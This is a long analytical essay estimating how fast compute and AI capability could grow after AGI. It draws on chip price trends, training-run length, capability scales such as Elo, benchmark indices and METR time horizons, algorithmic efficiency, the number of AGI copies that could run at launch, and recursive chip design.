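Compute per dollar can be compared more directly with the 30-month trend. The cost of training a leading model has risen 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, doubling about every six and a half months. If compute grows fivefold a year while cost grows 3.5-fold, compute per dollar grows 1.43-fold a year (5 / 3.5) and doubles about every 23 months. This lies between the 30-month trend and the more recent 20-month estimate. The agreement is reassuring but only approximate, because the two growth rates come from separate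 datasets. On these figures, higher spending explains nearly 80 percent of the growth in training compute. With a constant budget, training compute would have doubled about every two years instead of every five months.

The developers' total spending has risen about as steeply. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These sums include running models for customers as well as training and research. OpenAI has also published the electrical power of the computers it uses, and Epoch AI reports that this power has tripled each year. OpenAI's computing power must have grown faster, since newer chips do more calculations per watt.

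### The supply of chips

Across the whole industry, too, growth in purchased computing power has come more from higher spending than from lower prices. The quarterly data behind Epoch AI's recent price estimate imply that spending on AI chips rose 16-fold in constant dollars, from about $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold over the same period, so buyers together got 40 times as much computing power in the last quarter as in the first.

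This growth has since slowed. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's H100, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July 2026 quarter. Other suppliers have had large increases. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. It shipped about 65 percent more chips, which were on average about 20 percent more powerful.

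Chip sales add to the world's total computing power, which has grown at a different rate. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total capacity of available AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the rush of 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will gradually slow to the same rate. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest single data centre has also doubled every seven months since August 2024.

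The largest training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips indefinitely. Their compute has grown fivefold a year, but a factor of about 1.4 of that comes from longer runs. The computing power working on a run at any one time has therefore grown 3.6-fold a year, only a little faster than the world's total, which has grown 3.3-fold. If growth in the total slows to 2.5-fold, the largest runs will have to either grow more slowly too, take a growing share of the world's chips, or last longer.

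### How long a run can last

Training for longer has been a fairly easy way to use more compute, because it doesn't require more chips. Across 38 leading language models since 2020, Epoch AI found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year. It expects this growth to stop once runs last around nine months, because a very long run commits developers to methods and hardware that will soon be out of date.

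Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date. Starting earlier allows more training time but means using older chips and algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate *g* per year, then a run of *L* years is worth

*L* × *e*<sup>−*gL*</sup>,

which is highest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI assumes that compute per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year and algorithms threefold. Then *g* = ln 1.35 + ln 3 = 1.40, and the best length is 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months. With uncertainty about the inputs, the range is about 6 to 14 months. Most of the pressure to keep runs short comes from the algorithms. If only chips improved, the best length would be more than three years.

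If the trend since 2020 continues, leading training runs will reach the limit on length in about May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If run length then stopped growing and the other contributors to compute growth kept their pace, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. It would double every six and a half months, still more than four times as fast as the 30-month trend. Developers could make up for the lost growth by adding chips faster or by spreading a run across several data centres, at a higher cost per run.

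### The trends side by side

The table gives doubling times in months, converted from yearly growth rates where needed. The rows down to memory bandwidth show what a fixed budget buys. The rest show amounts of computing, money or time, most of which grow with spending.

| What doubles | Months to double | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit speed per dollar, 470 GPUs (the 30-month trend) | 30 | 2006–2021 | Epoch AI |
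| 32-bit speed per dollar, GPUs common in machine learning | 25 | 2006–2021 | Epoch AI |
| 32-bit speed per dollar, best-value GPUs each month | 35 | 2006–2021 | Epoch AI |
| Speed per dollar of AI chips, weighted by spending | 20 | 2023–2025 | Epoch AI |
| 16-bit speed per dollar, Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 24 | 2007–2025 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar, Nvidia data-centre GPUs | about 110 | 2007–2025 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
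| Training compute, before deep learning | 21 | 1952–2010 | Sevilla and colleagues |
| Training compute, 15 well-known systems | 3.4 | 2012–2018 | OpenAI |
| Training compute, excluding the very largest systems | 6 | 2010–2022 | Sevilla and colleagues |
| Training compute, leading language models | 5.2 | since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| Cost of training a leading model | 6.6 | recent years | Epoch AI |
| Length of leading training runs | 25 | since 2020 | Epoch AI |
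| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 9 | since 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of all available AI chips | 7 | since 2022 | Emberson |
| Computing power of the largest AI data centre | 7 | since August 2024 | Epoch AI |

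## What a doubling of compute buys in capability

The compute a fixed budget can buy doubles about every 30 months. For capability to grow at least as fast, twice the compute has to make an AI at least twice as capable. This is hard to judge because intelligence has no natural unit.

"Twice as much" only makes sense on a scale with a true zero. A room at 20°C isn't twice as hot as one at 10°C, and in Fahrenheit the same two rooms are at 68 and 50 degrees. Similarly, two students who score 80 and 40 percent on one maths exam might score 30 and 5 on a harder one, so neither ratio measures how much better the first student is at maths. A doubling of capability is therefore defined only on a chosen scale, and the usual scales for AI produce very different measurements of the same progress.

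### Prediction error

Language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text. Their error, which researchers call loss, is larger the less probability they gave to the piece that actually came next. As developers have used more training compute, this error has fallen along a fairly smooth curve, known as a scaling law:

error = *E* + *A* × *C*<sup>−α</sup>

Here *C* is training compute and *A* is a constant. *E* is the error that would remain however much compute you used, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest is the reducible error, and the exponent α determines how quickly it falls as compute grows.

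Doubling *C* multiplies the reducible error by 2<sup>−α</sup>. With the historical exponent of about 0.05, this factor is 0.966, so each doubling removes about 3.4 percent of the reducible error. Halving the reducible error takes 20 doublings, or about a million times as much compute. That would take 50 years on the 30-month trend, or less than nine years if training compute kept growing fivefold a year.

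These figures are sensitive to the exponent, which depends partly on how much of the error you treat as irreducible. If α were 0.15, each doubling would remove about 10 percent of the error, and halving it would take about 17 years on the 30-month trend. The curve may also not continue. Genewein and colleagues note that scaling laws have predicted performance very well over a limited range, but that simple versions sometimes break down.

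A 3.4 percent reduction in reducible error can greatly raise the probability a model gives to a long text, because the error is the logarithm of a probability and small changes compound. Suppose the reducible error is 1, measured in natural logarithms. After one doubling of compute, the model gives each correct piece of text about 3.5 percent more probability on average. Over a passage of 100 pieces, the probability of the whole passage rises about 30-fold. Both numbers describe the same improvement, and neither measures how much more useful the model has become.

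### Chess ratings

Chess has decades of data and a better measure of skill, the Elo rating, which reflects how often players beat each other. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64 percent of the time. In early 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten used these ratings to question the idea of an intelligence explosion, in a blog post for Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre. His graph shows the ratings of chess programs from the 1980s onwards. They rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the performance of chess algorithms both grew exponentially.

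Felten was replying to the mathematician I. J. Good, who had argued that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an explosion of intelligence. If designing machines is like playing chess, exponential growth in a machine's intelligence would produce only linear growth in its skill at designing other machines. Felten works through a case in which intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. Over time *T*, it grows roughly as *T* log *T*, barely faster than linearly. Felten finds such diminishing returns very plausible for machine design, but doesn't claim to know that they apply.

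If AI in general is like chess, the 30-month trend would add about the same number of rating points every 30 months, rather than doubling capability each time. Chess ratings probably overstate the effect of hardware, because better algorithms account for part of their rise.

However, an Elo rating is itself a logarithm. A lead of *d* points corresponds to odds of 10<sup>*d*/400</sup> to 1, so a player who gains 120 points doubles their odds against any given opponent. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning. Felten calls Elo the natural measure of chess skill, and for many purposes it is. A program rated 1,200 points above its opponent has odds of 1,000 to 1 in its favour, but it would be strange to call it 1,000 times better at chess. Still, someone who cares only about winning could reasonably prefer the odds, and on that scale chess programs have improved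 exponentially.

### An index of test scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a much wider range of abilities. Epoch AI built it from nearly 40 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI. A single benchmark can't distinguish between models once they get nearly everything right. The index avoids this by estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. A model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve that depends on its capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. Models rank higher if they do well on hard benchmarks, and benchmarks count as harder if capable models do badly on them. The index can compare two models that took different benchmarks by using other models that took both.

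The numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score of 300 would not mean that a model is twice as capable as GPT-5. The gaps between scores are more meaningful, although they depend on the assumption that the S-shaped curve fits every benchmark.

In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the highest score on the index has risen in a roughly straight line, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way. In Epoch AI's data, it rose from 137 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Training compute grew exponentially over the same period, so the pattern resembles Felten's graph of chess ratings.

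If the whole rise of 14 points a year came from training compute, and every doubling adds the same number of points before and after AGI, the 30-month trend would add roughly 2.4 points a year. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, which is 2.3 doublings (log<sub>2</sub> 5), so each doubling added about 6 points. The 30-month trend provides 0.4 doublings a year.

This overstates the effect of compute, because algorithms also improved. If the rise came instead from effective compute, which combines the two, and effective compute grew tenfold a year, then it doubled 3.3 times a year and each doubling added 4.2 points. At that rate, the 30-month doubling trend would add about 1.7 points a year. Both calculations are illustrations rather than forecasts.

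Comparing models of different sizes from one family gives a more direct estimate. Meta trained every Llama 2 model on the same amount of text, so the compute for each was roughly proportional to its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The 70-billion-parameter model took about ten times as much compute as the 7-billion-parameter model and scored 15 points higher. The largest Llama 3.1 model took about 50 times as much compute as the smallest but scored only 14 points higher.

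| Basis for the estimate | Points per doubling of compute | Points a year on the 30-month trend |
|---|---|---|
| Recent progress, all credited to training compute | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| Recent progress, all credited to effective compute | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2, from 7 to 70 billion parameters | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1, from 8 to 405 billion parameters | 2.4 | 1.0 |

The Llama estimates are rough, because the 90 percent intervals for the two smallest models are each about 16 or 17 points wide. But they suggest that training compute alone added less than 6 points per doubling. The 26-point gain from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 took 21 months, but would have taken nearly 11 years even at the highest rate in the table.

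The number of points per doubling also changes over time. Epoch AI found that the best scores rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The long-run growth of training compute hardly changed, so if it explained all of the gains, the points per doubling would have risen from about 3.4 to 6.5. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. It also advises caution about scores from before 2023.

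There may have been another jump since. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's progress on the index has roughly doubled since October 2025. Tom Davidson discusses the same findings in *Updates from METR report* (2026) and points out that growth in compute did not accelerate.

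These jumps were upwards, so they don't contradict a lower bound. But they seem to have come from better methods rather than more compute, and the cautious version of the hardware argument assumes that methods stop improving. The lower figures in the table are therefore a better guide to what that version guarantees.

### The length of tasks

Progress looks much faster when capability is measured by how long a task takes people. METR's researchers introduced this approach in Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, that ranged from choices that take a person a second to projects that take 30 hours. Skilled people attempted most of the tasks, which gave each one a typical human time. AI systems then tried the same tasks, and the researchers fitted a curve to each system's results:

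chance of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, *t* is how long the task takes people, and β is how steeply the system's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The system's time horizon, *h*, is the length of task at which it has a 50 percent chance of success. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. The AI is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

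The horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. It doubled about every seven months over that period (207 days, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240). Requiring success 80 percent of the time made horizons four to six times shorter, but they doubled at almost the same rate.

Recent growth has been faster. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses 228 tasks, the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, and gives the earlier trend as a doubling every four months.

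On this scale, the horizon has roughly doubled with each doubling of compute. Training compute doubles about every 5.2 months, and the horizon doubles every 131 days, or about 4.3 months. If training compute accounts for all of the horizon's growth, each doubling of compute has multiplied the horizon by about 2.3. If effective compute accounts for it, the factor is about 1.8. But these estimates have the same weakness as the index example, since much of the improvement may have come from new training methods.

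Linear progress on Epoch AI's index and exponential growth in METR's time horizon can be two ways of plotting similar results. METR's formula uses the logarithm of the horizon where Epoch AI's index uses capability, and the logarithm of something that grows exponentially rises in a straight line.

Hours are probably not a direct measure of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). If capability were proportional to hours, that release would have added more capability than all earlier AI research. Cotra doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the 95 percent interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

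Multiplying the horizon by the same factor isn't always equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

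The trend in time horizons seems more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

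Long tasks are the hardest to measure. METR's January 2026 set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only 5 had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates. In May 2026 METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The problem would get worse after AGI, because there is no human time to measure for tasks that people can't do.

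METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can usually check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google on the tasks that AI completes there. At 80 percent success, the horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred these horizons from index scores, so some of the gap could come from the conversion. But OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolated trend, which is a stronger reason to doubt that the doubling time applies to ordinary work.

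METR's own results suggest a similar gap. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI in its November 2026 update, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Earlier, Kwa and colleagues found that AI did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but improved about as quickly on both. The similar rate of improvement supports using the trend more widely, though even the messier tasks had automatic scoring.

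### Small gains on a test, large gains in use

Felten's argument and the index both suggest that capability grows roughly with the logarithm of compute. If so, the minimum growth from hardware is slow and steady, with each 30-month doubling of compute adding about the same few points. The claim that capability doubles every 30 months would then be false, or at least meaningless, on the scale that researchers use to compare models.

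The usual reply is that people want AI to do things rather than score points on tests, and a few points can make a large difference to what it can do. One reason is that long tasks consist of many steps. If an AI gets each step right 99 percent of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps (ln 0.5 / ln 0.99). If its success rate on each step rises to 99.5 percent, it has an even chance of finishing 138 steps. Its score on a test of single steps would rise by half a percentage point, while the length of task it can manage would double.

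Davidson thinks that a moderate increase in the index recently led to a large increase in the amount of AI research that AI could do, after adjusting for quality. Genewein and colleagues' list of recent achievements includes translating Bun, a 500,000-line program, into another programming language in under two weeks. Someone who looked only at the index would see a gain of about 14 points a year and could easily miss how much had changed.

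This is a good answer to the claim that linear scores mean slow progress, but it doesn't show that twice the compute doubles what AI can do. In the example with steps, the task length doubled because the error rate halved. If the error rate per step followed the scaling law with an exponent of 0.05, doubling compute would cut it by 3.4 percent and lengthen the tasks by only about 3.5 percent. Horizons have grown far faster than that, which suggests that better training methods mattered a great deal, or that errors in real tasks fall much faster than errors in predicting text.

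Usefulness also doesn't rise evenly with scores. An AI that is nearly good enough to run a laboratory unsupervised might need only two more points, which it could gain within a year or two on the 30-month trend. Another AI might need 20 more points before it could do anything importantly new. We can't tell from recent experience which case is more likely after AGI, because the large practical gains came while the index was rising by 14 points a year, and hardware alone would add perhaps one or two.

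### More work at the same quality

The case for proportional growth is much stronger if capability means the amount of work done. Counting jobs doesn't require a scale of intelligence. Twice as many copies of an AI, or the same number running twice as fast, can do twice as many jobs in a day, provided there is enough separate work for them and enough memory to run them.

METR distinguishes this kind of growth from growth in the time horizon. It counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because the problems could be split among many people or many copies of an AI. With twice the compute, an AI company could solve the whole set twice as fast, but its AI's time horizon would still be one hour.

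More copies can sometimes also solve harder problems, if each has a small, independent chance of success and someone can recognise a correct answer. If one attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance, there is about a 10 percent chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds, and about an 18 percent chance with 200, so doubling the compute nearly doubles the chance. The benefit shrinks as success becomes more likely. If each attempt has an even chance, a second raises the total only from 50 to 75 percent. Extra attempts don't help with problems the AI can't solve at all, and they help less when nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one. This is often the case when choosing a research direction, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was right.

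There is no comparable reason to expect the quality of an AI's thinking to grow in proportion to compute. A bigger training run usually produces a better model, but neither prediction error nor the index is evidence that twice the compute makes it twice as good. The time horizon comes closest to such evidence, but it combines the effects of more compute and better methods.

An owner with a fixed budget also has to choose between running more copies of the same AI and training a larger one. Ten years of the 30-month trend would give 16 times as much work from the same AI. Spending the extra compute on a larger training run instead would add between 10 and 24 points to the index, at the rates in the table, but the owner could then run fewer copies of the new model because larger models need more compute to run.

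## Growth without new chips: better algorithms and more copies

The fixed-budget calculations so far mostly assume that the software stays the same. But developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation, so the same chip can do more useful work next year than it does now. The 30-month trend counts only hardware, which is one reason growth after AGI could be much faster.

### How to measure an algorithm's progress

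Researchers measure growth in algorithmic efficiency by choosing a score on some test and estimating how much compute the best methods needed to reach it in an earlier year and a later one. If the compute needed falls ninefold in two years, efficiency has grown threefold a year.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) applies this idea to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold efficiency gain a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The equivalent estimate for image recognition is 2.5-fold, with a wider interval of 1.4-fold to 8-fold.

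A newer estimate is higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to put models on one scale of capability, and then fitted a simple relationship:

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability extra compute adds, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since models in one generation share training methods. On average, *k* was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Getting a year's improvement from compute alone would take *e*<sup>0.297/0.168</sup> times as much compute, so efficiency grew about sixfold a year.

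Because *k* is in the exponent, small errors in it change the estimate a lot. Estimating *k* from Llama 2 alone gives fourfold growth a year, while using Llama 3.1, whose larger models gained less from their extra compute, gives twentyfold. The full range is from a factor of 1, which would mean no progress, to a factor of 50. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure because they can't explain why it is so high.

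*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates, including the two older ones above, and gets 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. Threefold is therefore a reasonable central figure and sixfold is possible, but nobody has measured the rate precisely.

### A faster floor

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, which includes a factor of 2.5 for higher spending. Without that factor, growth is 4.5-fold (1.5 for cheaper chips times 3 for better algorithms), which they lower to "at least" four. The slower trend, in which compute per dollar doubles every 30 months, gives almost the same result (1.32 × 3 = 3.96). At fourfold growth a year, the amount of work a fixed compute budget pays for doubles every six months.

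This could serve as a rival floor, with doublings five times as frequent as on the 30-month trend. The gap widens quickly:

| What keeps improving | Yearly factor | Doubling time | Growth over 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip prices only (30-month trend) | 1.32 | 30 months | 2× |
| Chip prices and algorithms | 4 | 6 months | 32× |
| Chip prices, algorithms and spending | 10 | 3.6 months | about 316× |

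The faster lower bound depends on more assumptions. One is that the work stays the same, because the estimate measures how cheaply AI can do jobs it can already do. Genewein and colleagues point out that more advanced AI might need much more compute, and that some users would have to pay for it anyway. In cyber-defence, for example, year-old AI may be cheap but useless against attackers who have newer AI.

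Another assumption is that research keeps producing improvements at the same rate. Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, and some, such as removing duplicated text from the training data, can only be made once. The field has kept up its rate of progress while hiring very quickly. Tadepalli cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022. A company that stopped increasing its spending on chips might well stop hiring too, and its algorithms would then probably improve more slowly, unless AI took over the research.

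### Prices and capacity

Prices offer a more direct measure of what a budget buys. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of reaching a given benchmark score from April 2024 to late 2025. It multiplied the number of tokens (pieces of text) each model used on a test by the lowest price per token from any provider. Counting tokens matters because reasoning models can be cheap per token but use many of them. Among the best-value models, the cost of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year.

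A price includes the seller's profit margin, so competition can lower it even if the technology doesn't improve. To separate the effect of competition from that of better technology, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these, so sellers can't charge much more than they spend on hardware without losing customers. After allowing for cheaper hardware, the cost still fell about threefold a year, which is their estimate of the contribution from better algorithms.

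On these figures, a tenfold fall in price breaks down into a factor of about 1.3 for hardware, 3 for algorithms and 2.5 for competition and anything else. In a fivefold fall, the last factor is only about 1.3. On a log scale, competition and other factors would account for roughly 15 to 40 percent of the fall. There is also some direct evidence of competition, since prices of closed models with middling scores on a science test dropped suddenly while those of comparable open-weight models did not.

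The threefold estimate is rough, with a 90 percent interval of about 1.5 to 6.8 for the science test. How fast the price falls also depends heavily on the score. Across open and closed models, the price of the highest scores on that test fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year across six benchmarks, but most of the fastest declines were recent and may not continue.

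Developers can also reduce the compute needed to run a model by using more compute in training. They can train a small model for longer than usual, or train it to imitate a larger one. According to an estimate Tadepalli cites, a tenfold reduction takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Some of the recent savings may therefore depend on training compute that keeps growing, which the faster floor doesn't allow.

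AI that meets a fixed standard has become cheaper to use, but the best AI hasn't. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whole benchmarks had stayed level or risen, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. Epoch AI expects that demand for compute may soon exceed supply, which would raise the price of the most capable models even as efficiency improved. Prices can therefore understate technical progress as well as overstate it.

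Profit margins don't affect estimates of physical capacity. Li found that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Better memory may explain part of this gain.

### Copies available at launch

Better algorithms make growth faster. The compute left over from training gives a single jump when AGI arrives, because developers can use it to run copies of the AGI.

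By a common approximation, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text, and running it takes about two per parameter for each token it reads or writes. In the time the training took, the same computers could therefore run enough copies to process about three times as much text as the model was trained on. The model's size doesn't change this ratio, because both operation counts are proportional to it.

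Suppose the first AGI is trained on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days. The same computers could then generate about 5 million tokens a second. If matching one human worker takes 10 tokens a second, they could run about 500,000 copies. Chips usually do fewer useful calculations per second when generating text than when training, but even at a tenth of the training rate, they could run about 50,000 copies.

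Going from one copy to 50,000 takes nearly 16 doublings, or 39 years on the 30-month trend, but in this example it happens as soon as training ends. The jump could be much smaller. If the AGI had to write 1,000 tokens of reasoning for each token in the example, the same computers could run only 50 copies.

Developers also have computers that they don't use for training, and the industry is building many more. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the compute produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on the best current models, or billions based on cheaper ones. It bases this on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, which limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Delays in building data centres could postpone the use of some of this compute, and today's agents are less capable than AGI. But if the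 first AGI needed about as much compute to run as today's best models, there could soon be millions of copies.

### Testing the 25-fold estimate

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how fast AI research effort would grow from better efficiency and more computers. The computing power needed to run a given AI falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run AI grows about 2.5-fold, so the number of AIs can grow 25-fold a year. If a constant share of them do research, and effort rises in proportion to their number, research effort also grows 25-fold a year.

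The 2.5 is well supported, since it matches Epoch AI's figure for recent chip sales. The tenfold fall in cost is more doubtful. MacAskill and Moorhouse base it on the price of using GPT-3.5, which was $20 per million tokens in late 2022. Less than three years later, a better model cost about $0.04, or 500 times less.

Some of that drop must come from cheaper chips, and some may come from competition. Cheaper chips also contribute to the 2.5-fold yearly growth in available computing power, so multiplying that growth by the price drop counts their effect twice. If we use the threefold estimate for algorithms instead of the price drop, the number of AIs grows 7.5-fold a year, not 25-fold.

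MacAskill and Moorhouse support the tenfold figure with a second argument. Effective training compute grows about tenfold a year, and they say that each doubling very roughly halves the cost of running an AI of a given ability. But in a footnote, they derive a less favorable rule for language models. Developers usually scale a model's parameters and training data together, so a model with half the parameters also uses half the data and takes a quarter of the compute to train. By this rule, halving the running cost requires four times the effective training compute. A tenfold increase cuts the running cost by a factor of only about 3.2 (√10), which is close to the estimate from open-weight prices. The number of AIs would then grow about eightfold a year.

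Eightfold growth a year still means a doubling every four months, but about 30 percent of that growth, on a log scale, depends on higher spending. With a flat budget, a threefold gain from algorithms and a 1.35-fold gain from cheaper chips bring growth back to about fourfold a year. The footnote's rule suggests an even lower figure. Effective training compute would also grow about fourfold a year, and under the rule this would only halve the compute needed to run a given AI each year. Adding the gain from cheaper chips gives growth of 2.7-fold a year, or a doubling about every eight months.

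The 25-fold figure could also be too low. It leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training run, which Anthropic informally estimated to be worth another factor of three a year. It also counts only extra copies, not smarter AIs. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario for the decade after AI matches human researchers, research effort grows fivefold a year, a factor of 2.5 from better algorithms times a factor of 2 from more computing power. That is much easier to defend than 25, although it too assumes that computing power doubles every year.

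### Gains that appear only at large scale

Algorithmic progress may depend partly on growth in compute, although the faster floor treats the two as separate sources of growth. Some algorithms save a larger share of the compute in a big training run than in a small one, so they seem to improve as runs grow, even if nobody has changed them. If training runs stopped growing, this part of the progress would stop too.

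In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models with at most 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards. They removed improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to perform as well as before. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

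Gundlach and colleagues also compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimate that algorithms had become about 3,400 times as efficient since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of this gain came from switching to transformers and from balancing model size and training data better. Both changes save more compute at larger scales.

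All the other improvements they counted total only a factor of 2.6 over 11 years, or about 9 percent a year. If these alone continued on a flat budget, combining them with the 30-month trend would lower the faster floor to 1.44-fold growth a year, a doubling every 23 months instead of every six.

The choice of baseline can make algorithms appear to improve when they haven't. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their network for each token, which makes them about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at any scale. If a developer trains a larger one each year without changing the design, efficiency appears to grow 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but stays the same relative to ordinary transformers.

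One reply is that the owner of the first AGI would probably already be training at the largest scale. If someone invented a design that improved on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM, the owner would get the full benefit without buying more chips. A flat compute budget would mainly stop old inventions from becoming more valuable. Progress would then depend on how often new ones appeared. Limited compute could make them harder to find, because an algorithm that helps only at large scale shows little benefit in a small test.

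How much this matters depends on whether progress comes from a few breakthroughs or many small improvements. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 percent of the gains to the transformer. *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes only about 20 percent to it and finds no clear slowdown in progress after it arrived. That estimate comes from models that developers actually built, including large ones. But newer models also tended to use more compute, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute. The experiments separate the two properly, but only for very small models. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test whether their sixfold estimate depends on scale.

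The 9 percent figure is probably too low. The experiments didn't test improvements in training data, and they leave a 6.5-fold gap between their total and the earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. Even if improvements that work at any scale filled the whole gap, they would add only about 29 percent a year. Combined with cheaper chips, that would double the effective compute a fixed budget buys about every 16 months. The study also covers only innovations up to 2023, so it misses most of the progress in reasoning models. It cites an estimate that this progress was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, although reasoning models also cost much more to run.

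## When AI designs and builds the chips

The 30-month trend reflects how quickly human engineers have made computing cheaper. Those engineers didn't think any faster as the chips got faster. If AIs did the engineering and ran on the chips they designed, each improvement would speed up the search for the next one, and the doubling time might shrink.

### Doublings that get shorter

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in "Staring into the Singularity", an essay from the 1990s. The economist Robin Hanson (1998) quotes the main passage in *Singularity*. Human researchers double the speed of computers every two years. AIs with the same ability and initial speed would also need two years for their first doubling. They would then think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Computing power would reach infinity four years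 after the start.

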